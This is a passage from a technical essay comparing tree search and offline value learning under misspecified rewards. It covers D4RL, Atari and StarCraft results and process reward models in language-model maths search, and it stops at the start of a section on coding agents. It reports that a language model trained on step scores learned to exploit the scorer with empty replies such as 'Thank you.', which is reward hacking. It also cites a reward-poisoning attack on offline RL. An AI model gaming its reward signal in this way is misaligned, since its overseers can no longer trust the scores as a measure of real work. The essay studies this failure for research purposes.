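The most striking result is in the first row, for Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. In the medium data, it stayed up for 457 steps on average. ATAC kept it up for 808 of 1,000 steps when trained on the task reward, and for more than 997 when trained on any of the wrong rewards. The task reward counts every upright step as well as speed, so an agent that only avoids states at the edge of its data still gets most of the reward.

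The protection weakens in the medium-replay rows. An agent that is still learning moves in many different ways, so many policies stay within its data, and the reward determines which of them is learned. With the negated reward, ATAC's score on Hopper fell from 101.5 to 48.1, and PSPI's from 101.4 to 31.0. ATAC still did much better than imitation there, so some protection remained. The weakening matters because a fair comparison between a value learner and a planner like MuZero would give both this kind of replay data. If the agent that produced the data was pursuing a misspecified bonus, its buffer will contain many repetitions of the loop that earns the bonus.

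HalfCheetah cannot fall, and every recorded run lasts 1,000 steps, so a pessimistic learner has no shortened runs to avoid. On the medium data, the learners did about as well as imitation. The medium-expert data mix good and mediocre running, and a learner can run either way for a whole run without leaving the data. On these data, ATAC with a wrong reward scored in the forties, well below imitation. With data from experts alone, all five algorithms reached about expert level on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with every reward.

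Li and colleagues suggest training on zero, random and negated rewards as a routine check of a dataset. They measure positive bias by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst of the three results. With 100 as the best achievable score, ATAC's results give a positive bias of 11.8 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. The check requires a way to measure the task return.

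### What the removed falls explain

In their wrong-reward experiments on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also deleted the transitions in which the robot fell. When a fall is marked as the end of a run, the learner assumes that nothing follows, as if the data showed a safe place to stay forever. Under the negated reward, which penalizes every step upright, falling at once would then be an attractive way to stay within the data. With the fall deleted, the run stops without a marked ending, and pessimism applies to whatever would come next.

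So two things changed at once, and Li and colleagues ran the task reward without the falls to separate them:

| Learner and dataset | Task reward | Task reward, falls removed | Negated reward, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, Hopper random | 5.6 | 18.8 | 30.5 |
| ATAC, Hopper medium-replay | 101.5 | 99.4 | 48.1 |
| IQL, Walker2d medium | 78.4 | 39.3 | 53.3 |
| CQL, Walker2d medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
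| CQL, Walker2d medium-replay | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| CQL, Walker2d medium-expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 28.0 |

Once the falls were removed from the Walker2d data, CQL did as badly with the right reward as with wrong ones. Li and colleagues suspect that its value estimates become unstable without marked endings. Its collapse there is therefore little evidence for or against its ability to cope with wrong rewards. ATAC's medium-replay result is clearer, since its score dropped only two points when the falls were removed and another 51 when the reward was flipped. On Hopper's random data, about half of ATAC's apparent gain from a negated reward came from removing the falls.

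The way settings were chosen also made the wrong rewards look better. For every dataset and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of the pessimism parameters and kept the one with the best task score. A designer who has only the wrong reward could not do this. For ATAC, the selected settings were more pessimistic for the negated reward than for the task reward on eight of the ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets, and equally pessimistic on the other two. This fits the theory, but it also means that a designer who tuned pessimism on a good reward would probably use too little for a bad one.

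The theory does not easily explain the decision transformer's results. Although the method has no pessimism, it scored 60.7 on Hopper's medium-replay data with zero rewards, against 26.7 for plain imitation. Evidently, something other than pessimism makes it possible to learn well from these datasets with a wrong reward. The decision transformer also sees up to 20 past steps, which may account for part of the gap.

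### Robot arms that gain by dawdling

The second set of experiments is closer to the fork. Li and colleagues used 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as pushing an object or inserting a peg. Each dataset had ten runs by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with added noise. They scaled the task reward to between −1 and 0, so its negation gives up to 1 on every step. Runs end early if they succeed and otherwise last 500 steps, so under the negated reward, delaying yields far more than finishing, as with a flat bonus in the nook.

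Averaged over the 15 tasks, ATAC succeeded in 73% of attempts with the task reward and 71% with the negated one, while IQL's success rate fell from 69% to 56%. Imitation, which uses no reward, also succeeded in 71%, so on these data the reward made little difference to ATAC on average. On individual tasks, negating the reward made ATAC do better at peg insertion (92% against 82%) but much worse at locking a door (62% against 100%).

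This is partly because the data still contained information about the task. Li and colleagues marked success as an ending, after which the arm counts as staying at the goal forever, and cut off failed runs without that mark. The original Meta-World has no such signal, and Li and colleagues say its data would generally lack the positive bias because every run would last 500 steps. A designer can therefore add this protection through the way recordings end, but the task doesn't provide it by default.

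### An earlier sighting and later uses

Two years earlier, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) had already screened offline datasets to find those where the reward matters. The final version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), replaced all rewards with zero or with the dataset's average. It reports results for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. With zero rewards, the raw return fell only from 4,138 to 3,830 on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and from 1,046 to 955 on Hopper's.

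AWR was gaining little from the right reward here, so removing that reward could do little harm. A return of 4,138 is about 36 on the D4RL scale, which is what plain imitation scored on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data in the later paper. The result therefore need not contradict the losses that Li and colleagues found on the same kind of data. Shin and colleagues also show that AWR with zero rewards is simply imitation. In two mazes where the recorded agent wandered between random targets, the return fell sharply, from 104 to 55 in the smaller maze and from 135 to 35 in the larger one. Shin and colleagues tested only constant rewards, which favour no route, whereas a negated reward or a bonus in the nook favours a bad one.

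Later researchers have mostly used the finding to choose better tests. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets for comparing methods that learn a reward from human preferences, because a dataset on which any reward works cannot show which method learned the better reward. Many tasks in the new datasets proved too hard for existing methods, even with plenty of feedback. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same datasets for the same reason.

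Zero, random and negated rewards are also fairly crude errors, and a method that tolerates them may still fail when the wrong reward favours behaviour that the data cover well. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops an attack that deliberately corrupts the stored rewards. An attacker can choose to reward well-covered behaviour, and a careless designer can do the same by accident, as with the recorded nook.

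Filtering the data is a more practical use. Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which simulated robots incur costs for unsafe behaviour, deleted every transition with a cost, and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16, while the best specialised method for each dataset did so on seven. But ATAC incurred about three to six times the permitted cost on the four tasks that involve driving in circles, even though every step it had learned from was safe.

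The same approach would work in the fork. If we delete the transition for staying in the nook, going left is worth 1 at $b = 1$, plus whatever low value the learner assumes for continuing, so the learner chooses right. But someone has to recognise the loop as an exploit first, and then it is simpler to remove the bonus from the stored rewards.

### Can a planner be pessimistic too?

Proposition 1 does not require the value function to be learned without a model. Li and colleagues extend their analysis to several model-based methods, including MOReL and MOPO, which learn a model from fixed data and then optimise a policy inside it. In their version of MOReL, a transition counts as known if all the models that fit the data agree about it. Any other action gives a reward of $-X$ and leads to a state where the agent receives $-X$ at every step forever. MOPO subtracts a penalty that depends on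 the model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues tested neither method, but they prove that a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward is pessimistic enough if $X$ is large. For MOPO they only sketch the argument, which needs a penalty about as large as the largest possible return.

The proof assumes that the planner finds the best policy in its model, which a limited search may not do. Take the row of paying cells whose logs stop after three, and let $X = 1$. Leaving the data is then worth −10, so left is worth $2.71 - 7.29 = -4.58$ and an unlimited search goes right. Exhaustive searches without leaf values score the two routes as follows:

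| Steps looked ahead | Left, logs stop after three cells | Right corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.71 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 6.561 |
| No limit | −4.58 | 6.561 |

A three-step search never reaches the edge of the data, so the penalty has no effect on it. A four-step search incurs the penalty once and still goes left. Pessimism in the model corrects the misspecified reward here, but it doesn't help a short search find the prize.

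The penalty can count against the good route when returns are averaged. If the corridor has its side doors again and nobody recorded what lies behind them, a five-step simulation that turns right and then acts at random has a 15 in 16 chance of leaving the data through a door. Its average return is 0.41 without the penalty and −1.90 with it, while left scores 1.32. UCT would therefore prefer left at first, although the best five-step path on the right is still worth 6.561. An offline learner that takes the maximum over next actions ignores the doors.

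Pessimistic leaf values would fix the depth problem. If the search stops after three steps and adds leaf values of −10 for the end of the recorded row and 9 for the third corridor state, it gets −4.58 and 6.561, the same as an unlimited search. A planner can gain the same protection, but in a short search most of it has to come from values learned offline. Ordinary MuZero has no such penalty. Its networks would have to extrapolate beyond the third cell, and after three cells that each gave a reward of 1, they would probably predict the same for the fourth.

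## Search and value learning compared on the same data

No experiment found so far directly compares how shaping affects tree search and offline value learning. Such a test would give both methods the same replay data, vary only the shaping bonus, and score both on the task reward. The closest studies give search and value learning the same data or the same trained network, but they score agents on the reward the agents trained on. They show how well the methods perform with inaccurate models and value estimates, which can cause the same wrong choice as a misleading bonus.

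### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a planner at the fork searches every path three steps deep, adds leaf values and goes left. Any of three faults could be responsible:

| Fault | What is wrong | Right | Left | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward error | The nook pays a bonus of 1 | 6.561 | 10 | Use the task reward |
| Model error | The model predicts a dead end three steps down the corridor | 0 | 5 | Use an exact simulator |
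| Leaf-value error | The value network rates the third corridor state at 4 instead of 9 | 2.916 | 5 | Use exact leaf values, or search five steps |

When the error is in the model or the leaf values, the bonus here is 0.5, so going right is also correct under the shaped reward. Finding the cause of the wrong turn requires replacing the reward, the model and the leaf values one at a time to see which replacement changes the choice.

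MuZero's model predicts rewards as well as transitions, which makes reward errors harder to distinguish from model errors. The fault is in the reward if the model accurately predicts a misspecified bonus, but in the model if it predicts a bonus in a cell that has none.

Deeper search affects value, reward and model errors differently. Shah and colleagues note that $H$ steps of exact lookahead multiply the largest leaf-value error by $\gamma^H$. Five steps leave 59% of the error at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 95% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Searching deeper does not remove a reward error. A model error can get worse with depth, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction.

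### Worse play with an exact model

In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) isolated the leaf-value error. They took Atari agents trained for 50 million frames with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. These agents normally take the action with the highest Q-value. Hallak and colleagues added a search that tried every action sequence up to four steps deep in an exact emulator, with the agent's own Q-values at the leaves. Scores fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was worst with a single step of search.

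In one Breakout position, the ball is dropping and the paddle should move left. The agent's Q-values for that position correctly favour left, but one step of search gives left the lowest score, so the agent moves right. The agent has usually moved left in such positions, so its value estimate for the state after that move is realistic, and it is low because the agent is about to lose the game. The agent has rarely seen the states that follow the other moves, and it overestimates their values.

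Choosing the highest estimate turns noise of this kind into a bias. Suppose the familiar action is worth 6 and three unfamiliar ones are worth 5 each. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 after the familiar action and 2 after the others. With one step of search, the highest of the three unfamiliar estimates averages 6.69, compared with 6 for the familiar action. With two steps and four actions per state, the familiar action leads to four leaves and the unfamiliar ones lead to twelve in total. Ignoring discounting, the highest estimate averages 7.03 among the four and 8.26 among the twelve.

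Hallak and colleagues measured the noise with the Bellman error, the gap between an action's Q-value and its value after one step of lookahead. On average, the error for the agent's usual action was 1.5 times lower than for other actions in Breakout and two times lower in Frostbite. One step of search selected the agent's usual action in 18% of states in Breakout and only 2% in Frostbite.

Their correction subtracts a penalty from every action except the usual one:

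$$\gamma^d\left[\sqrt{\ln A}\left(\delta_e\sqrt{d}-\delta_o\sqrt{d-1}\right)-\frac{\delta_e-\delta_o}{\sqrt 8}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the search depth, $A$ is the number of actions, $\delta_o$ is the Bellman error of the usual action and $\delta_e$ is the average error of the other actions. With errors of 1 and 2, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a search depth of two, the penalty is 1.76 for four actions and 2.70 for the 18 actions in Frostbite.

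The corrected search beat the uncorrected one at every depth in every game except Asteroids, where the two did about equally well. Its scores rose steadily with depth. At a depth of four steps, it more than doubled the original agent's score in several games and multiplied it by about five in BeamRider. Hallak and colleagues also tuned a constant that scales the penalty, so some of the improvement may come from tuning.

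The correction is a form of pessimism that favours what the agent already does. If a bonus has taught the agent to go left at the fork, the correction penalises going right.

Training with search from the start avoids the problem, because the agent learns from the states its search leads to. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN agents this way for two days on identical hardware, without the correction. Agents that searched four steps ahead outscored those that searched one step ahead in all five games reported. In Asteroids, the scores were 17,929 and 2,093.

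### Models that fit only familiar behaviour

MuZero's model is trained only to predict the rewards, values and action probabilities from real play after a series of imagined moves. It doesn't have to predict the next screen. Since the real play comes from the agent's own behaviour, the model gets little training on other behaviour.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (a balancing task), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. At sampled states, they compared the model's predicted discounted reward with the real one for every possible action sequence, eight steps long in Cart Pole and four in the other two. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Even for the agent's own behaviour, errors grew with the length of the prediction.

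In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also inaccurately estimated the value of policies the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model gets that policy's value wrong.

He and colleagues then tested planning. They replaced the value network's leaf values with random playouts inside the model, which removed that network's errors from the comparison. They also gave the search a uniform prior, so it was free to try any action. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this search failed completely with the learned model. In Cart Pole, it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search with the true model.

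With the usual policy prior and enough simulations, planning in the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The prior steers the search towards actions the agent already favours, for which the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that simulated paths had smaller prediction errors with the prior than without it.

This protection makes it harder to recover from a misleading bonus. If training has lowered the prior for going right, the search rarely tries the corridor, as in the earlier example with side doors. Raising the prior would make the search try the corridor sooner, but an agent trained to prefer the nook would probably also have a poor model of the corridor.

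### Search during training and during play

*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) introduced MuZero Unplugged, a version of MuZero that learns entirely from stored data. It is built around a procedure called Reanalyse, which repeatedly reruns the tree search on stored states with the latest networks, then trains the policy network on the new visit counts. MuZero Unplugged does not use pessimistic value estimates or penalize leaving the data.

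They tested it on recordings of 46 Atari games from RL Unplugged, a standard collection of offline data. In one experiment, they kept the data, the network and the value targets the same and changed how the policy network learned and how the agent chose its moves. The median normalised scores, in per cent, were:

| Moves chosen by | Policy trained by imitation | Policy trained by CRR | Policy trained by Reanalyse |
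|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 54.0 | 155.6 | 203.2 |
| Highest value one step ahead | 159.2 | 153.0 | 239.9 |
| Tree search | 169.7 | 172.5 | 265.3 |

CRR (critic-regularised regression) is an offline method that uses a value function to filter out bad recorded actions and imitates the rest.

Choosing moves by tree search instead of by value helped with every kind of training, and added 19.5 points with CRR. Switching from CRR to Reanalyse added 86.9 points even when the agent chose its moves by value. As in the experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, most of the benefit of search came from using it in training.

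Some of that benefit may have little to do with planning. An agent that picks the action with the highest value doesn't use its policy network to choose, yet it did much better when that network had trained on search results. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the richer targets improved the internal representation that the policy and the values share. Similarly, when the policy learned by imitation, training the model to predict five steps ahead instead of one raised the score of an agent choosing by value from 105.0 to 159.2, even though the agent still looked only one step ahead when it acted.

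The value learner in this experiment was also fairly weak. Its target was the next five recorded rewards plus the estimate for the state after them. Unlike fitted Q iteration, it never takes a maximum over actions, so it measures how well the recorded behaviour did on average. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero Unplugged with published CQL results on five games. With 1% of the data, CQL scored higher in Pong (19.3 against −16.2) and Q\*bert (14,012 against 6,953). With 10%, it scored higher only in Pong. The networks also differed, so these scores are a rougher guide than the controlled experiment.

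Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023, *AlphaStar Unplugged*) could not get the same method to work in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. Their data came from 1.4 million games between human players, recorded from both sides. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no intermediate rewards. When they trained the policy on search results, it collapsed onto a few actions with overestimated values.

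They therefore used search only during play. Their MuZero Supervised agent learns to imitate the human players and to predict who will win, and the search then uses both. The main alternative, an offline actor-critic, also starts from imitation but then improves its policy much as A2C does, using only the recorded games. A second version, called emphatic, reweights these updates to make training more stable.

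| Agent | Elo rating | Wins against a strong built-in bot |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 1578 | 95% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 1563 | 97% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| MuZero Supervised without search | 1425 | 92% |
| Imitation alone | 1380 | 88% |

All five agents used the same data and the same basic network. The actor-critics trained on 11 billion frames in total and the others on 10 billion. Search raised the rating of an otherwise identical agent by 153 points, an expected score of about 71% against the version without search. The search agent led the better actor-critic by only 15 points, an expected score of about 52%, and won slightly less often than it did against the bot. Search and value learning practically tied here, and search was slower during play.

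Ordinary offline Q-learning won no games against the same bot. The actor-critics avoided this failure by keeping their value function fixed on the results of human play. When Mathieu and colleagues let the value function follow the changing policy, performance rose at first and then fell. Search did not keep improving performance either. When they trained a new policy on the moves that search had chosen and searched again with that policy, the agent played worse than after the first search.

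Coverage probably explains much of the difference from Atari. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, while StarCraft II has about $10^{26}$ at each step. The StarCraft II recordings can contain almost none of these actions, so a search that tries unrecorded ones depends heavily on guesses.

### Looking one step ahead instead

If errors build up along a simulated path, a shorter path should do less harm. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get five in a row right only 59% of the time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, therefore replaced the tree in MuZero Unplugged with a single step of lookahead. Their method, ROSMO, trains the policy towards

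$$p(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and the model predicts the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The policy shifts towards actions that look better than the current state's estimated value.

At the fork, with exact values and equal starting probabilities, one such update gives an 83% probability of going right when $b = 0.5$ and a 97% probability of going left when $b = 1$. Good values make up for the short lookahead, but they also include the error in the reward.

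Liu and colleagues compared four methods on 12 Atari games, using the same recordings, network architecture and hardware. On a scale where 100% matches the agent that collected the data, the two methods that look ahead with a learned model, ROSMO and MuZero Unplugged, scored 194% and 151%. CRR and CQL, which learn values without such a model, scored 105% and 83.5%. ROSMO reached 150% in one hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. The rewards were the real game scores, so these results don't show how the methods handle misleading rewards.

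Smaller tests on simple tasks looked for the cause. In Catch, where the best possible score is 1, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the recorded agent's actions with random ones:

| Share of actions replaced | MuZero Unplugged | ROSMO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.92 |

MuZero Unplugged uses a deterministic model, which cannot represent several possible outcomes of the same action. It did badly with only 1% of the data, with a small model, and when it searched deeply with many simulations. Limiting the search depth recovered much of the performance lost to deep search. This is the best evidence that errors compound along the search path, because the data, the model and the training method stayed the same.

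The gap on Atari is harder to interpret. ROSMO also trains its policy to imitate recorded actions that look better than average, which MuZero Unplugged does not. When Liu and colleagues removed the imitation term in Ms. Pac-Man, ROSMO did worse, especially with little data, so the shorter lookahead can't be credited with all 43 points. Liu and colleagues also used a smaller version of MuZero Unplugged than the original to save computing time.

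### With and without search, with and without a penalty

The cleanest test of adding search to an offline learner is *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its method trains several models on the same fixed data. During each simulated run, it gives more weight to the models that have predicted that run well so far. It then trains a policy and a value function on simulated experience, subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagree.

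One version used tree search to choose actions in about 10% of the simulated states, with 50 simulations each. The other never searched. Neither version searched during the final tests, so the comparison measures only what search adds to training. Chen and colleagues then repeated it without the penalty. The D4RL scores were:

| Data | No search | Search | No search, no penalty | Search, no penalty |
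|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 62.5 | 65.5 | 44.0 | 36.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 93.9 | 101.8 | 91.8 | 84.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 97.5 | 95.1 | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 71.1 | 74.5 | 55.4 | 60.6 |

With the penalty, search helped on two of the three medium-replay datasets and raised the overall average by 3.4 points. That gain comes from two datasets, HalfCheetah medium (up 19 points) and Walker2d medium-expert (up 25). On the other ten, search lowered the score by 0.4 points on average. On both datasets with large gains, the version with search also trained for at least twice as many epochs, which may explain part of the improvement. Search also increased training time on Walker2d medium-replay from 8 hours to 77.

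The version without search also trains on simulated experience, so it is not a pure value learner, and model error can affect both versions. Chen and colleagues also adapted a MuZero variant, Sampled EfficientZero, to the same datasets. It did much worse than their method despite taking longer to train. They point out that it relies on a single model and does not account for uncertainty.

In a separate test on controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, the models were given the exact reward function, so they had to predict only the transitions. Search reduced the average tracking error from 28.0 to 20.6. This suggests that search can help when the reward is correct and only the transitions are uncertain, although results varied considerably across the three training runs.

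The penalty makes this the closest available experiment to a test of shaping. Chen and colleagues changed the reward during training, kept the data fixed, and compared agents with and without search. On the medium-replay data, removing the penalty lowered scores by an average of 14.7 points with search and 6.6 without it. This fits the idea that search exploits errors more thoroughly when nothing discourages it. Over all 12 datasets, however, scores fell slightly less with search, by 13.9 points against 15.6. Neither pattern is reliable, because each result comes from only three training runs and the runs differed widely. The test of shaping is also indirect, because the penalty discourages the agent from exploiting bad predictions, whereas a shaping bonus is meant to guide it through the task.

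Other studies cover only part of the missing experiment. Li and colleagues' work on confounded logs compared several potentials, but only for a learner that gathered new experience, and it did not test tree search. The survival-instinct experiments varied the stored rewards for offline learners, but they did not test a planner either.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared planning and reinforcement learning on the same recordings. Model-free reinforcement learning did best with plenty of high-quality data. Planning did better in new layouts, with less data, and when the agent had to join pieces of different runs. MuZero Unplugged, by contrast, did poorly with 1% of its data, so that weakness may not apply to planners in general. The recordings contained no rewards, so there was no bonus to mislead either method.

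The missing experiment would need little beyond the code that Liu and colleagues have published and the Atari recordings, which already store a reward with every transition. A researcher could add a bonus to selected transitions, train MuZero Unplugged, ROSMO and CQL on the altered data, and score all three on the original game. Repeating the search with an exact emulator and the same altered rewards would help separate the effect of the bonus from the learned model's mistakes.

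## Step-by-step scores in language-model search

Researchers have run a version of the missing experiment with language models by scoring the same written solutions in several ways and checking the top-scoring ones against the correct answers. A model solving a maths problem writes a series of steps, and only the final answer shows whether it succeeded. Designers use a process reward model, a network trained to score each step, to judge the work earlier. If a search adds up these scores, a long series of plausible steps can outscore a short correct solution, much as the nook's repeated bonus outweighed the prize in the corridor.

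### Reasoning as a tree of text

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) treats reasoning as a decision process. A state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and an action is the next step. The task reward is 1 for a correct answer reached by valid steps and 0 otherwise. MCTS can search this tree as it searches a game tree. Unlike MuZero, it doesn't have to predict the next state, because the next state is always the current text with the new step added. The scorer is the learned part that can mislead the search.

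Language-model search differs from MCTS in a learned model in other ways. A language model could write almost any step, so the search considers only the few that the model proposes. Designers often leave out discounting, so step scores add up at full weight. Many systems use beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial solutions at each stage and discards the rest. Unlike UCT, which eventually returns to neglected branches, beam search cannot return to a discarded one.

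### Sum, product or minimum

Suppose the scorer gives each step a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Here are four solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct: three steps at 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.857 | 0.95 |
| Padded and wrong: seven steps at 0.8, one at 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.063 | 0.3 |
| Short and doubtful: 0.95, 0.5, 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.451 | 0.5 |
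| Long and correct: twenty steps at 0.95 | 19 | 0.358 | 0.95 |

The sum ranks the padded wrong solution above the short correct one because every extra step adds to the total, even if its score is low. The product ranks that pair correctly, but it shrinks with every step, so it ranks the doubtful three-step solution above the correct twenty-step one. The minimum ranks both correct solutions highest, but a single mistakenly low score can give a good solution a low rank.

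Cinquin and colleagues compared these rules on 23 sets of maths problems. A small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each rule picked one. The rules chose from the same eight solutions, so only the scoring differed:

| How the rule combined the step scores | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Last step's score only | 72.7% |
| Minimum | 72.2% |
| Average | 72.1% |
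| Product | 72.0% |
| Maximum | 68.8% |
| Sum | 67.6% |

Adding the scores did worse than ignoring them and taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 71.4% of the time. Cinquin and colleagues don't report how long the chosen solutions were, so padding is a likely but untested cause.

### The same choice in training

The choice matters more when the scores train the model. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step on. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with a minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, step $t$ receives

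$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

Suppose a failed solution has four steps, and the scorer can give negative scores:

| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| More planning | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Next calculation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

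The sum rewards the planning even though the solution failed. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to plan but never solved the problem.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, using a process reward model that had learned from human judgements of individual reasoning steps. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 48.3. (The paper prints 49.3, which doesn't match its five separate scores.) Training only on whether the final answer was right also gave 48.3, but took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

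Using the minimum delayed exploitation of the scorer but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", which the scorer rated highly. This happened in every run that used process scores alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the scorer's left-to-right design, which makes it rate a step without knowing that nothing follows. The minimum does not correct this because a reply with no reasoning contains no bad step. In the example above, the minimum is 0.8 for stopping after the planning and −0.6 for trying and failing. The reward is still misspecified, so only a different reward can fix the problem.

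Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average by five points, to 53.3. A single 40-question contest accounted for 4.5 of those points. On two other base models, the gain was two or three points.

### A correct step may be useless

A step's quality is whether the step itself is correct, while its value is the chance of reaching a correct answer from there. Restating the problem might score 0.99 for quality but leave the chance of success at 40%. A substitution might score only 0.9 but raise that chance to 70%. A search would choose the restatement if guided by quality and the substitution if guided by value.

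Values shouldn't be added up either. When the only reward comes at the end, the latest value already estimates the whole return, so adding earlier values would count the same expected success many times. A designer can safely add the change in value, $V(s') - V(s)$, which is zero for a step that leaves the chance of success at 40%. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, so the intermediate values cancel when the changes are summed.

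Cinquin and colleagues tested whether an existing process reward model could serve as a value function. Its scores correlated with whether the final answer was right at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were therefore less reliable early on, when a search has to choose a direction.

Tree search guided by this scorer did no better than picking one of eight complete solutions by its last score. Picking from eight got 72.7% right, compared with 71.9% for the better version of beam search and 71.2% for MCTS. MCTS avoided the least reliable scores by writing every solution out to the end and scoring only the last step, but it generated about 11 times as much text as picking from eight. Its average was pulled down by one benchmark, MMLU-STEM, where it got 31.7% against 74.0%, which the paper doesn't explain. On the other 22 benchmarks it averaged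 73.0% against 72.6%. Always extending the partial solution with the highest score got only 46.0% right and reached a final answer about half the time.

### Values learned from stored attempts

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) had already trained a value function on partial solutions, generating the bad examples from valid ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used real attempts on a much larger scale:

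1. Four DeepSeek models of different sizes wrote a total of 14 solutions to each of about 50,000 problems.
2. The researchers cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model finish it from there.
3. They labelled each result correct, incorrect or unfinished, and dropped the problems that the smallest model never solved, which left about 45,000.
4. They trained a network to predict the label from any point in the completed part.

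This produced 2.5 million labelled attempts. The value is the predicted chance of "correct". Unlike fitted Q iteration, the method uses no bootstrapping and takes no maximum over actions. It learns how often the smallest model succeeds from a given point, and that rate may be too low for a stronger model.

The search writes two continuations of each partial solution, each about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and keeps the ones with the highest values. At the end, the finished solutions vote on the answer, with their values as weights. With a budget of 256 solutions, the average accuracy on four American maths contests was:

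| Scorer | Weighted vote, no search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| New value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen process reward model | 39.8% | 40.2% |

An unweighted vote scored 39.7%. Search added 2.5 points with the new value model and 0.4 with either of the others. When Wang and colleagues kept the final vote but chose the continuations at random, accuracy fell, so the values helped guide the search.

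This is weaker evidence for value over quality than it seems. Math-Shepherd also learned from completed attempts, so its scores are closer to values than to judgements of quality. Neither it nor the Qwen model was trained on the long solutions that the DeepSeek models write, and Wang and colleagues suspect this mismatch explains the two models' poor results. Whether the training data covers such solutions may therefore matter as much as the kind of score.

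The new value model also performed worse outside its training data, which consisted of completions by a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When it guided a model with 7 billion parameters, search beat an unweighted vote by 5.9 points. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the lead was 1.4 points, and search lowered accuracy on one of the four contests from 67.0% to 59.6%.

Guided search can also fall behind independent sampling as the number of samples grows. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), search guided by process rewards started more than 20% ahead of repeated independent sampling, but the lead shrank with more samples. In another test, independent sampling overtook search guided by a value model at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. The losses were larger on harder problems. This is probably because a search that discards a good beginning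 loses every solution that would have followed from it, while a mistake in one independent sample doesn't affect the others.

### Searching over programs

Coding agents face a similar problem when they search over whole programs. An agent edits a program, runs the tests it has, and continues from one of the versions so far. *SpecBench* measures how far this drifts from what the designer wanted on 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees tests that each check one feature. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine the same features, and take the difference in pass rates:

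$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

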